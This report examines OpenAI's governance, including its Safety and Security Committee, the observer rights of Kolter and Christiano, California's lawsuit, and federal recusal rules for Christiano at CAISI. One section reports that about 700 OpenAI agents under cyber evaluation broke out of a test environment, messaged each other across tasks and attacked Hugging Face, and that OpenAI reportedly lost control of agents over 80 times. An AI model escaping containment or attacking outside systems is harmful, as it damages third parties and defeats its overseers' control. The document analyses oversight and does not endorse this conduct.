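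Another clause requires Group directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity. A person who sits on both boards should therefore apply the same test to a safety question on either board. Deciding what counts as a safety question is difficult, because commercial decisions such as a launch date or a budget for computing power can have large consequences for safety, and neither agreement defines the boundary.

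The SSC's chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the Group. This rule keeps the chair free of a Group director's duties to shareholders, but on its own it would also deny him the information that directors receive. The observer seat makes up for this by giving him, under California's memorandum, "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings". He also receives all the information regularly shared with the Group's directors, and anything else they receive about AI safety and security.

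These are better terms than NVCA's model contract offers investors, because the California memorandum covers committees and lists no grounds for exclusion. It does not mention legal privilege or a right to speak, though the detailed contracts could. The right to information covers only what the Group's directors receive, so if staff never tell the directors about a problem, the chair will not learn of it from his observer seat.

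### Kolter's rights and Christiano's

Christiano has no publicly known written rights equivalent to Kolter's. The agreements give observation rights to the SSC's chair, and Christiano is an ordinary member. The OpenAI Foundation set out no terms for his seat when it announced his appointment.

| | Kolter | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation board | Voting director | Voting director |
| SSC | Chair | Member |
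| Vote on the Group board | None | None |
| Group board meetings | Written right to attend all of them | Observer; no published terms |
| Group committee meetings | Written right to attend all of them | No published right |
| Group directors' papers | Written right to all regular papers and any extra safety information | No published right |
| Public basis for the observer seat | Agreements with both states | The Foundation's announcement |

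OpenAI may well treat Kolter and Christiano identically. Its plan for a second Foundation-only director to observe the Group board was already on its structure page before Christiano took the seat. But if the Group asked both men to leave a committee meeting, Kolter could object that OpenAI had promised two attorneys general he could attend, while Christiano would have to rely on unpublished terms or goodwill. If Kolter stopped chairing the SSC, his successor would inherit the written right to attend.

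Christiano can also get information without the observer seat. As a Foundation director he can ask for what he needs to oversee the company, and under the California memorandum the Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees. If the two organisations disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation board decides. This right of access is useful, but it belongs to the Foundation rather than to each director, so in a serious dispute Christiano would need the support of colleagues, most of whom also sit on the Group board.

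### The one-year deadline

The agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the recapitalization, by 28 October 2026. Christiano joined on 9 September. As the Delaware Department of Justice summarises it, Delaware's condition is that the Foundation should have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the Group's board. Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that condition.

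California's wording is more ambiguous. It requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair serve only on the Foundation's board (the memorandum calls the Foundation the NFP, for "not-for-profit"). If "current" refers to people who were directors in October 2025, one of them should have left the Group's board, and a newcomer would not count. There is some support for this reading on OpenAI's structure page, where the company predicted that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation.

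The more natural reading is that the person must be a director when the deadline arrives. The clause is meant to give the Foundation more directors who do not also run the business, and a new director does that as well as an existing one. Not For Private Gain had reason to hold OpenAI to the strictest terms, but in November 2025 it hoped OpenAI would fill the position with a new, independent director. Christiano's appointment therefore probably met the deadline in both states. The Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general but did not mention the deadline.

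### From company staff to the SSC and back

Suppose OpenAI's staff have finished testing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. They assess it under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The framework sets capability thresholds in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Board members do not vote at this stage.

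The SSC then reviews the release. Christiano and Kolter take part as full members, so their votes count for most here. The committee can accept the company's assessment, ask for more data, require further safeguards or halt the release. If it asks for stricter limits on who can use the model's hacking abilities, the decision goes back to the Group, where staff have to build the limits and managers have to find the time and money.

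If the Group's board discusses the delay, Kolter and Christiano can observe but not vote. They may hear that the directors are impatient or that a competitor is about to launch, and they can report this to the SSC. If the Group ignored the SSC, the Foundation could try to enforce its contract or replace Group directors. Kolter and Christiano could vote on the Foundation's response, but they would have only two of its board's eleven votes.

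There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and fairly calls it encouraging. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

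Only the SSC's chair is barred from serving as a Group director. The other members in September 2024 were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who all sit on the Group's board. If they are still members and nobody else has joined, Christiano's arrival raises the number of members independent of the Group's board from one of four to two of five, and the Group's directors still hold a majority. The agreements do not specify whether the committee decides by majority vote, and the September 2024 board resolution that sets out its authority is not public.

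The chain can also fail before the SSC has anything to vote on, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests.

### The Hugging Face attack and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's own reports, an independent investigation and press coverage.

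A team at OpenAI noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

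No public evidence shows whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The committee had the authority to intervene, because it oversees the development of models as well as their release, but its part-time members could not act on a problem they did not know about. An observer seat would not have helped much either, because Kolter was entitled to whatever safety information reached the Group's directors, and staff far below the board appear to have made the important decisions. After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation.

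A power to halt releases is also of limited use when a model can do harm before release. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, but OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the recapitalization, so it does not reflect the division between the Foundation and the Group or the SSC's power under the agreements to stop a deployment. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules, but this framework mostly covers models in external use.

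OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, as having critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company was supposed to add safeguards for critical models to the framework before any model reached that level, but had not. It paused some training and evaluation in August and promised to update the framework, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, AFP reported, six days before Christiano joined the SSC.

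The SSC's role is unclear. Not For Private Gain describes the pauses as the company's decisions and mentions no committee vote. Kolter's testimony does not help, because he gave it months before the release. The SSC may have reviewed Astra thoroughly in private, or it may have approved safeguards while the company was still devising them. Publishing the date and result of its review would reveal very little that a competitor could use.

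### Not For Private Gain's assessments

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal, mainly because of the SSC's approval rights and the rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission. It doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently separate their duties to the two organisations. If their main loyalty was to the business, it argued, the Foundation's power to hire and fire Group directors would be meaningless.

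Not For Private Gain also objected to the Foundation's financial incentives. The Foundation holds a warrant that will give it many more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI presents this as a way for the public to benefit from its success. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant might bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. This concern seems reasonable, although the Foundation's 26% stake already creates much of the same incentive.

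The coalition proposed five things to watch over the following year: whether directors took their two roles seriously, whether the Foundation appointed a new independent director with relevant expertise, whether it found an independent chief executive, whether the SSC got staff and consultants, and whether OpenAI published more about its decisions.

As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no chief executive, no second Foundation-only director and no public evidence of dedicated staff for overseeing the Group, though the Foundation had hired people to make grants. It also assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments, rating OpenAI compliant on five, including the SSC's power to halt releases, and "presumed compliant" on eight, including Kolter's observation rights. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the resources given to the Foundation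 and the independence of the Group's board. It rated the other four partial, uncertain or too early to judge.

Ten months after the agreements, a coalition of lawyers and advocates tracking them closely could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. This is weak evidence that OpenAI was breaking them, but it means the public has to take a lot on trust. The Group's first annual public report on its progress towards the mission was due soon afterwards, and the coalition asked that it describe how the SSC had used its authority and what staff the committee had.

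OpenAI has answered some of these criticisms indirectly. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after its discussions with the attorneys general and was better for them. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards for the Foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the public benefit corporation does the research and "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

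Not For Private Gain took his answer as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer. That may read too much into a reply about research staff, since the people who make models safe do work at the Group. But his answer was an odd way to describe the Foundation, whose committee can stop a release. Christiano's appointment soon afterwards did not give the SSC any staff, but it was a better response because he had no seat on the Group's board and had exactly the expertise the coalition had asked for.

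### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing practices. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

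The lawsuit's two reported claims are under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community. Neither is a claim that OpenAI broke the memorandum. Press reports describe no allegation about the SSC, although the complaint may mention the committee or the memorandum as background. Bonta did not need to rely on the memorandum, because under one of its clauses it does not determine either side's rights in other litigation.

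The case still matters to the SSC because the committee is responsible for overseeing how OpenAI chooses to test. Bonta attributed the Hugging Face attack to an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's testing choices. If the case goes to trial, the state could ask what the committee knew and when, and the answers would reveal more about its work than OpenAI has published so far.

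Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of violations. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also pointed to its efforts to understand what went wrong. No court has ruled on the allegations.

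Other critics have asked Bonta to examine the memorandum itself. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged him in 2026 to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to its commitments protect it well enough against conflicts of interest.

### Anthropic's trust and the White House accord

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it separates the people who choose directors from the directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect new members of the company's board (The Economist, *Non-profit motives*, 2023). When Anthropic announced the arrangement in 2023, it said that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. The trustees do not sit on the board, and they choose their own successors.

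A trustee and an OpenAI observer have almost opposite positions. The trustee can help choose the company's directors but does not attend board meetings as part of the role, so he depends on what the company and its directors tell him. Kolter and Christiano hear the Group's discussions directly. They can also vote to replace its directors, but they share that power with nine people who sit on the Group's board themselves.

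Anthropic's arrangement avoids this overlap, and a trustee who is unhappy with a director doesn't have to persuade that director's colleagues. But the trustees can't stop a particular release, as the SSC can. They can only choose directors they trust to make such decisions well, and replacing a director is a slow way to deal with a dangerous model. The trustees can also lose some of their power, because Anthropic's 2023 terms let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's Foundation is better protected here, because other shareholders cannot take away its special shares.

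The federal government has asked for less than either OpenAI or Anthropic already has. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including these two, signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that set up a weak committee would risk little more than embarrassment. OpenAI could presumably offer the SSC as its committee, although the SSC is part of the Foundation, not the company that builds the models.

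## How recusal works under US government ethics law

Two federal rules mainly determine what Christiano may do at CAISI. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for an official to work on certain matters in which he has a financial interest. A separate regulation on the appearance of partiality, 5 CFR 2635.502, carries no criminal penalty but covers more kinds of relationship. Both rules limit the government work an official can do after joining a company's board, but neither forbids him to join.

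The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes the executive branch's ethics rules, includes short hypothetical cases in its regulations that help show how it interprets them. None of the cases below involves an AI developer, so applying them to CAISI takes some guesswork.

### What section 208 prohibits

Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* bars an official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if he knows that he, or a person or organisation listed in the statute, has a financial interest in it. Under OGE's regulations, the matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. An official can break the rule without taking a bribe or favouring anybody. According to eCFR's *Purpose*, the statute is meant to protect the government from apparent conflicts as well as actual ones.

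Section 208 covers officers and employees of the executive branch, including temporary ones. The definition of an employee in eCFR's *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, OGE's main ethics code, also includes people whom a state government or other organisation has formally lent to an agency. A part-time official remains an employee on days when he does no government work. An outside contractor might not be an employee, and the title "adviser" does not show whether someone is one. The Foundation's promise that Christiano will recuse himself suggests that these rules cover him, although the Foundation did not give his employment category.

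Personal participation means direct involvement, including active supervision of a subordinate who does the work. Participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it does not determine the result. Advice and recommendations count, even when someone else makes the decision. A single contribution at a critical step may be enough.

Minor administrative help does not count as participation under section 208. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating. She may tell the investigators whether the agency has room to hire more staff, because that is peripheral to the investigation. Knowing about a matter is not participation either, so section 208 does not stop a recused official from reading the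 papers. An agency that wants to keep the papers from the official has to arrange that separately.

A particular matter is government business focused on specific people or organisations, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. Contracts, investigations and applications qualify, and a regulation that affects only one industry can too. Broad policy that affects a large and diverse group does not qualify.

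The effect on the financial interest is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss, and predictable if there is a real, not speculative, possibility of that gain or loss. In an OGE example, a part-time government adviser is a researcher at a university that has a contract with a fictional company, Alpha Medical, to help develop a kidney dialysis device. She may help evaluate Alpha's new heart device, because the result will not affect the university's contract, but she may not evaluate the dialysis device, because the contract requires the university to do any further testing that the government's reviewers make necessary.

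Under section 208, a tie to a company therefore requires recusal only if it is linked to someone's financial interest. The Foundation's footnote is broader. For example, a CAISI decision about whether to invite an OpenAI researcher to a technical workshop would have no predictable effect on the Foundation's finances, but it would plainly be an "OpenAI-related" matter.

### The Foundation's stake as an imputed interest

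The law treats some financial interests of other people and organisations as the official's own. These imputed interests include the interests of his spouse, minor children and general partners. They also include the interests of any organisation that he serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, or with which he is negotiating future employment.

This applies even to directors who own no shares and receive no fee. In another of OGE's cases, an employee of the Department of Education sits unpaid on the board of Kinder World, a nonprofit. When Kinder World applies to the department for a grant, she must stay out of the review because the grant will affect Kinder World's finances, even though she has nothing to gain personally. The rule is sensible because a person who has agreed to look after an organisation may favour it without thinking of personal profit.

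Christiano is in much the same position as the Kinder World director. His lack of equity in OpenAI removes a personal financial interest, but the OpenAI Foundation's interests are still imputed to him. The Foundation's best-known asset by far is its stake in OpenAI Group, which was 26% and worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization. Share issues since 2025 may have diluted the stake, and in September 2026 the Foundation described it only as "significant", without giving a percentage.

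The exact size of the Foundation's stake makes little difference to recusal, because OGE's regulations treat the dollar amount of a gain or loss as immaterial. At the October 2025 valuation, a government decision that changed the Group's value by 0.1 per cent would have changed the stake's value by $130 million. The size would matter more if Christiano asked for a waiver, because the official who grants one must usually find that the interest is not substantial enough to affect Christiano's service.

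An OGE exemption covers officials who serve on a nonprofit's board solely as part of their government duties. It would cover Christiano only if the government had assigned him to the Foundation's board, and nothing in the announcement suggests it did.

The duty to recuse probably also began before Christiano joined. OGE's rules on seeking outside work treat service as a director, paid or unpaid, as employment, so an official discussing a seat on the Foundation's board would have to stay out of matters affecting the Foundation's finances while those discussions lasted. The public does not know when Christiano's discussions began, or what he worked on at CAISI in the meantime.

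### An observer seat on its own

If someone observed the Group's board but had no position at the Foundation, section 208 would probably not impute the Group's financial interests to him, because its list of officers, directors, trustees, general partners and employees does not include observers. The investors in *Obasi* could at least argue that observers performed functions "similar" to those of directors, but section 208 has no such phrase, so the argument for excluding observers is stronger. The statute would still apply if the observer owned shares in the Group, was employed by it or was negotiating for a job there.

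The appearance rule is more flexible. Under *Personal and business relationships* (2025) in the Code of Federal Regulations, it applies when an official has a "covered relationship" with a party to a matter and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question his impartiality. The official should then stay out of the matter unless his agency decides there is no problem or authorises him to take part. The rule usually concerns a particular matter involving specific parties, such as a contract or investigation.

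Christiano's covered relationships include business and contractual ones, and those with any organisation he has served as a director, consultant or contractor within the past year. A Foundation director is clearly covered, and if Christiano left the board, the appearance rule would still cover the relationship for a year. An observer is harder to classify. An observer's confidentiality agreement is a contract, but the regulation refers to a "business, contractual, or other financial relationship", and a lawyer could argue that an unpaid promise to keep secrets is not financial. The rule also covers active participants in an organisation, such as people who help to direct it, and a non-voting observer might or might not qualify.

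These uncertainties probably don't matter much, because the regulation also has a catch-all. An official who thinks that other circumstances would raise doubts about his impartiality should go through the same process. OGE gives the example of a Defense Department employee who leads the testing of a new jet engine. Her lifelong best friend runs the manufacturer's aviation division and is responsible for promoting the engine. Friendship is not a covered relationship, but a reasonable person would probably question her impartiality. A reasonable person would surely also question the impartiality of an official who attended a company's board meetings and then tested its product.

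This rule does not allow the agency to consider the official's reputation for honesty when it decides, even though Christiano's supporters might regard his as the best safeguard available. That seems right, because the public should be able to trust an office without first judging the official's character.

The agency can authorise an official to take part under the appearance rule if the government's need for him outweighs the doubts his participation would raise. The factors it may consider include how much discretion he would have and how hard it would be to reassign the work. It need not put the authorisation in writing unless someone asks. Section 208 is stricter, because an official can take part in a matter it covers only if he has a waiver, qualifies for an exemption or disposes of the interest.

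### Five tasks at CAISI

Suppose that CAISI asked Christiano to do five pieces of work. The likely answers are these, assuming he has no waiver:

| Task | Section 208 | Appearance rule | The Foundation's footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a testing agreement with OpenAI | Almost certainly bars him | Bars him without authorisation | Covers it |
| Evaluating a rival's model | Probably allows it, but arguable | Recusal likely under the catch-all | Covers it |
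| Evaluating a foreign open-weight model | Probably allows it | Depends on the use of the results | Covers it |
| Drafting guidance for all frontier developers | Probably bars him | Mostly does not apply | Unclear |
| Advising on broad AI policy | Allows it | Does not apply | Probably does not cover it |

If the government negotiated a testing agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI Group would be a party to the contract. The terms could determine which unreleased models the government sees and how long before launch, which may take up the Group's time and money. Under OGE's regulations, a matter involving one company can affect an interest in its parent or subsidiary, so the Foundation's stake in the Group is enough to require Christiano's recusal. Christiano would have to avoid giving informal advice on the draft as well as taking part in the negotiations.

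It would be risky in a criminal case to rely on the counterargument that a voluntary agreement, under which no money changes hands, has no predictable effect on the value of the Group's shares. The appearance rule would apply anyway, although its definitions do not fit OpenAI neatly. They treat a corporation and the subsidiaries it controls as one "person", and deem a corporation to control a subsidiary if it owns at least 50% of the voting securities. Lawyers could debate whether the Foundation's sole power to appoint the Group's directors meets that definition despite its minority stake, but the catch-all would apply either way.

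**Evaluating a rival's model** is the hardest of the five. OGE's closest example concerns an employee of the National Library of Medicine who, with a spouse, owns most of a small computer company. The library asks the employee to review bids for a new search system. The company has not bid, but one of its competitors has. The employee may take part, because any effect on the company would be "at most indirect and speculative". On that reasoning, a Foundation director could evaluate a model from Anthropic or Google without violating section 208.

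But very few companies develop frontier models, and they compete for many of the same customers. If a poor test result delayed a rival's launch by two months, OpenAI could gain sales, and the Foundation's stake could rise in value. Whether that effect is direct and predictable depends on the facts. The case for recusal is weak if the test is research with no consequences for the release, and stronger if the test could block a launch.

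The appearance rule makes recusal more likely. In one of its examples, an official is trying to buy a restaurant from a property developer who has also offered to lease offices to her agency. A reasonable person would doubt her impartiality if she evaluated the developer's proposal or a competitor's. The parallel with CAISI is imperfect because those proposals were competing for the same lease, but it is closer if CAISI compares several companies' models on the same tests, as a buyer would compare bids.

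This may explain why Christiano's recusal covers all model evaluations, although that is an inference. If he evaluated only rivals' models, he would help set standards that CAISI might later apply to OpenAI. Rivals might also hesitate to show CAISI an unreleased model if one of its advisers sat on the board that controls OpenAI. Under a case-by-case approach, somebody would have to predict the commercial effect of every evaluation, and a wrong prediction could result in a crime. A blanket rule is easier to follow and easier for colleagues to check.

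**Evaluating a foreign open-weight model.** An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone can download and run it, and a government evaluation of it involves fewer commercial secrets. OpenAI would not be a party to the evaluation. Any benefit to OpenAI would depend on customers reading the results and changing suppliers, which is close to the speculative effect in the library example.

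The answer could change with the purpose of the evaluation. If officials planned to use the results to decide whether to ban the model, a ban could remove a cheap competitor from the US market, which would clearly benefit OpenAI, among others. A report that compared the foreign model with OpenAI's own would raise a different problem, because Christiano would be helping to describe a product of the company he oversees. If the evaluation has neither feature, the footnote bars him from work that federal law would probably allow.

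No single company is a party to guidance written for all frontier AI developers, but section 208 also covers matters that affect a discrete and identifiable class. OGE treats a regulation for companies that run meat-packing plants and safety standards for trucks on interstate highways as particular matters, but not a health and safety rule for all US employers, because that group is too large and diverse. Frontier AI developers are a much smaller class than meat packers, so guidance for them would almost certainly be a particular matter.

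The effect on the Foundation's finances is harder to establish. If companies can ignore the guidance without consequence, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the effect is speculative. If a developer must follow it to pass a government test or win federal contracts, the cost is much easier to predict. Christiano would probably have to stay out of drafting the second kind of guidance, and it would be prudent to stay out of drafting both.

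The appearance rule is less useful here because it mainly concerns matters with specific parties. CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, an ethics page for the health agency's staff, distinguishes a pending contract or grant, which involves specific parties, from general rulemaking, which does not. The Foundation's footnote is unclear on this distinction, but section 208 applies to Christiano either way, so he could comply with a narrow reading of the footnote and still break the law.

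Christiano may advise on broad AI policy, such as how the government should prepare workers for AI or how much it should spend on basic research. OGE similarly says that a proposal for broad health reform is not a particular matter, because it affects everybody, but that implementing the section that limits prescription drug prices is one, because it focuses on pharmaceutical companies.

A meeting about national AI strategy may turn to whether companies training the largest models should need a licence, and an official with a stake in one of those companies should then leave. Lawyers could disagree about exactly when a general conversation becomes a particular matter, so a careful ethics official would look at the agenda and settle the question beforehand.

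### When recusal removes too much of the job

Instead of accepting recusal, an agency can make an employee give up an outside financial interest if recusal would take him away from work so central that he could not properly do his job, or if nobody else could readily do that work. For this purpose, an unpaid board seat counts as a financial interest, even at a nonprofit. OGE gives the example of a Bureau of Land Management employee who is the unpaid vice president of a foundation for wild horses and is up for promotion to a policy post. Her foundation comments on all the bureau's grazing rules, so the bureau may require her to resign from the foundation before it promotes her.

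The rule is relevant to CAISI because evaluating models is a large part of its work. If Christiano's job is mainly to advise on evaluations, recusing himself from all of them would leave him with little to do, and the Commerce Department could have asked him to choose between the two positions. If he mostly advises on research or on ways to reduce risks, he would lose less of his work. The department has not said which is true. When an agency orders an employee to give up an interest, it normally allows no more than 90 days, and the recusal rules apply until the employee has done so.

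### Special government employees

A special government employee is a temporary official whom an agency takes on to work for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. The category lets agencies use outside experts who would not give up their main jobs. It would fit Christiano, whose primary role is at ARC, but no public source confirms that he is in it, and agencies also employ regular staff part-time.

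Section 208 applies in full to special government employees, but Congress relaxed some of the other rules for them. Section 209 forbids officials to accept outside pay for their government work, but it exempts special government employees and officials who serve without pay. Section 209 would not prohibit a regular employee from taking a genuine fee for serving on a board, because the fee would be for work as a director.

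Special government employees who sit on formal advisory committees can also get a waiver on easier terms. The appointing official must certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, but need not find that the financial interest is insubstantial. Advising CAISI does not by itself put someone on such a committee.

### Speaking for OpenAI to the government

Two other criminal statutes restrict officials who act for outsiders before the government. Section 205 forbids an official to represent anyone, even without pay, before a federal agency or court in a matter in which the United States is a party or has a direct and substantial interest. Section 203 forbids an official to accept pay for such representation, even when someone else does the representing.

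For regular employees, the bans cover matters across the federal government, but for special government employees they cover only matters that involve specific parties. A special government employee may not represent a company in such a matter if he has worked on it personally and substantially for the government. If he has served for more than 60 days in the past 365, he also may not represent a company in such a matter while it is pending before the department where he works, which for Christiano would be Commerce.

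If Christiano were a regular employee, for example, he could not attend a meeting between OpenAI and CAISI about a test to argue OpenAI's case. If he were a special government employee who had served 40 days and never worked on the test, sections 203 and 205 might allow him to attend. Whether he commits a crime could therefore depend on how many days he works, which is not public. Even if attending were legal, it would be unwise, because his colleagues at CAISI would be hearing a company's arguments from one of their own advisers.

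These statutes concern contact with the government on somebody else's behalf. They generally do not prevent a director from privately helping a company prepare for a meeting with the government, as long as he leaves the representation to others and takes no pay for it. The rule on government information limits what he can contribute to that preparation.

### Non-public government information

Officials may not trade on non-public information they learn through their government jobs, or let anyone use it improperly for private gain. The ban covers advice and recommendations as well as disclosure. If Christiano learned at CAISI that the centre was about to introduce a stricter test of hacking abilities, he could not tell the SSC, or urge OpenAI, for its own benefit, to improve its defences against that test, even without giving the reason. A separate statute makes it a crime for federal employees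 to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation, which would protect what rivals had told CAISI about their models.

Nobody expects an official to forget the general expertise in testing AI systems that he gained over years of government work. How to design a good test is clearly expertise, while a rival's score is clearly confidential information, but many cases fall in between. For example, if Christiano had seen three companies' models fail in the same way, he might warn OpenAI about that failure without naming the companies or even remembering where he first noticed it.

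Recusal helps by keeping an official from learning information he could later reveal, but it does not affect what he knew before it began. Christiano had worked at CAISI and its predecessor since 2024. The government's information rule restricts only what he takes from CAISI to OpenAI. His duties to OpenAI and any confidentiality agreement restrict what he can bring back.

### From disclosure to a written recusal

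The process normally begins when an official tells his agency about the outside position. Many senior officials file public financial disclosure reports, while most part-time advisers who must file do so confidentially. If an official's duties make a conflict likely, OGE's regulations direct him to warn his supervisor or whoever assigns his work, so that they can avoid giving him assignments that would create one. He should do this without waiting for the next annual form.

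He then asks an agency ethics official for advice. If he tells the official everything relevant and follows the advice in good faith, the agency will not discipline him for breaking the ethics regulations. If his conduct is a crime, following the advice does not guarantee that the Justice Department will not prosecute him, though prosecutors may take it into account. The conversation is not protected by attorney-client privilege, and ethics officials must report information about violations of the federal criminal code, so someone who may have broken the law needs his own lawyer.

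An official recuses by not taking part in the matter. The regulations in the eCFR generally don't require a written statement unless an ethics official or supervisor asks for one, or the official must prove compliance with an ethics agreement. They do recommend a written record as a precaution. In OGE's example, an assistant secretary of the interior owns a holiday property beside land that the government may add to a national park. The addition would raise the property's value. The assistant secretary can recuse by staying out of the matter, but would be wise to tell a superior in writing and to tell subordinates not to raise it.

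A useful recusal statement for Christiano would name OpenAI Group and the Foundation, define which evaluations and guidance he must avoid, and give a start date. Agencies often add a screener, a colleague who checks an official's incoming work against the statement. If a CAISI manager sent Christiano a draft report on a rival's model, the screener would pass it to someone else. If it was unclear whether the recusal covered a document, the screener would ask the ethics office before showing it to Christiano, because describing the problem to him in detail could defeat the purpose of screening.

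Screening works better for formal papers and meetings than for questions in a corridor or group chat, where colleagues may not realise they are asking about a covered matter. The screener should also be independent enough to say no to the person being screened. Informal questions and a screener's lack of independence could both be serious problems at a small office such as CAISI, where people know each other's work and expertise is scarce.

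### Enforcement

The agency is responsible for discipline, which can range from a reprimand to dismissal. OGE's director can order corrective action and recommend discipline. A violation of the ethics regulations does not by itself give outsiders a right to sue. A rival developer that suspected Christiano of helping to evaluate its model could therefore complain to the Commerce Department but could not sue him under the regulations.

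The Justice Department handles violations of section 208. A conviction can bring up to five years in prison, according to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a guide by the law firm The Federal Criminal Attorneys. That maximum applies to wilful violations, and the maximum for others is one year. The government can seek a civil penalty instead of a conviction.

Prosecutions appear to be rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, by TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement records, listed two under section 208 for fiscal year 2026. The count predates the end of the fiscal year in September and may omit cases in which another offence was the main charge. The low number could mean that ethics advice prevents most violations, or that nobody discovers them. Recusals are especially hard to police because colleagues would have to notice an official breaking his promise and then report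 him.

### What outsiders can check

If the Commerce Department gave Christiano an individual waiver under section 208, it would have to give a copy to anyone who asked, although it could remove information exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It would also have to send a copy to OGE. No comparable rule requires the department to publish a recusal statement. A journalist could request one under FOIA, but the department might withhold parts of it on privacy grounds or have no written statement to release.

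An authorisation under the appearance rule is even harder to find, because the agency can give one orally. Such an authorisation could not let Christiano work on a matter that section 208 covers, such as a testing agreement with OpenAI. But section 208 may not apply to the evaluation of a rival's model, so an oral authorisation could be enough under federal law to let him take part, even though the Foundation has promised that he will not.

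Outsiders are therefore more likely to learn that the government excused Christiano from a rule than that he followed it. The department could publish his recusal statement and name his screener without revealing anything about a company's models. Even then, the public would have to rely on CAISI's staff to know whether he stayed out of the work.

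## Recusal from model evaluations

Christiano has promised to stay out of "all model evaluations" at CAISI. An evaluation involves choosing the model, getting access to it, designing and running the tests, interpreting the results, telling the developer and deciding what to publish, and an adviser could influence some of these decisions without seeing a test result. CAISI's published reports are detailed enough to show where an adviser's opinion would matter most.

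### Choosing a model and getting access

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, so CAISI does not have a free choice of models. In September 2025 it reported on three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

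CAISI again used OpenAI models for comparison in 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These comparisons make the reports "OpenAI-related" too, so a narrower recusal that let Christiano evaluate Chinese models would have helped CAISI very little unless CAISI left OpenAI's models out of the comparisons.

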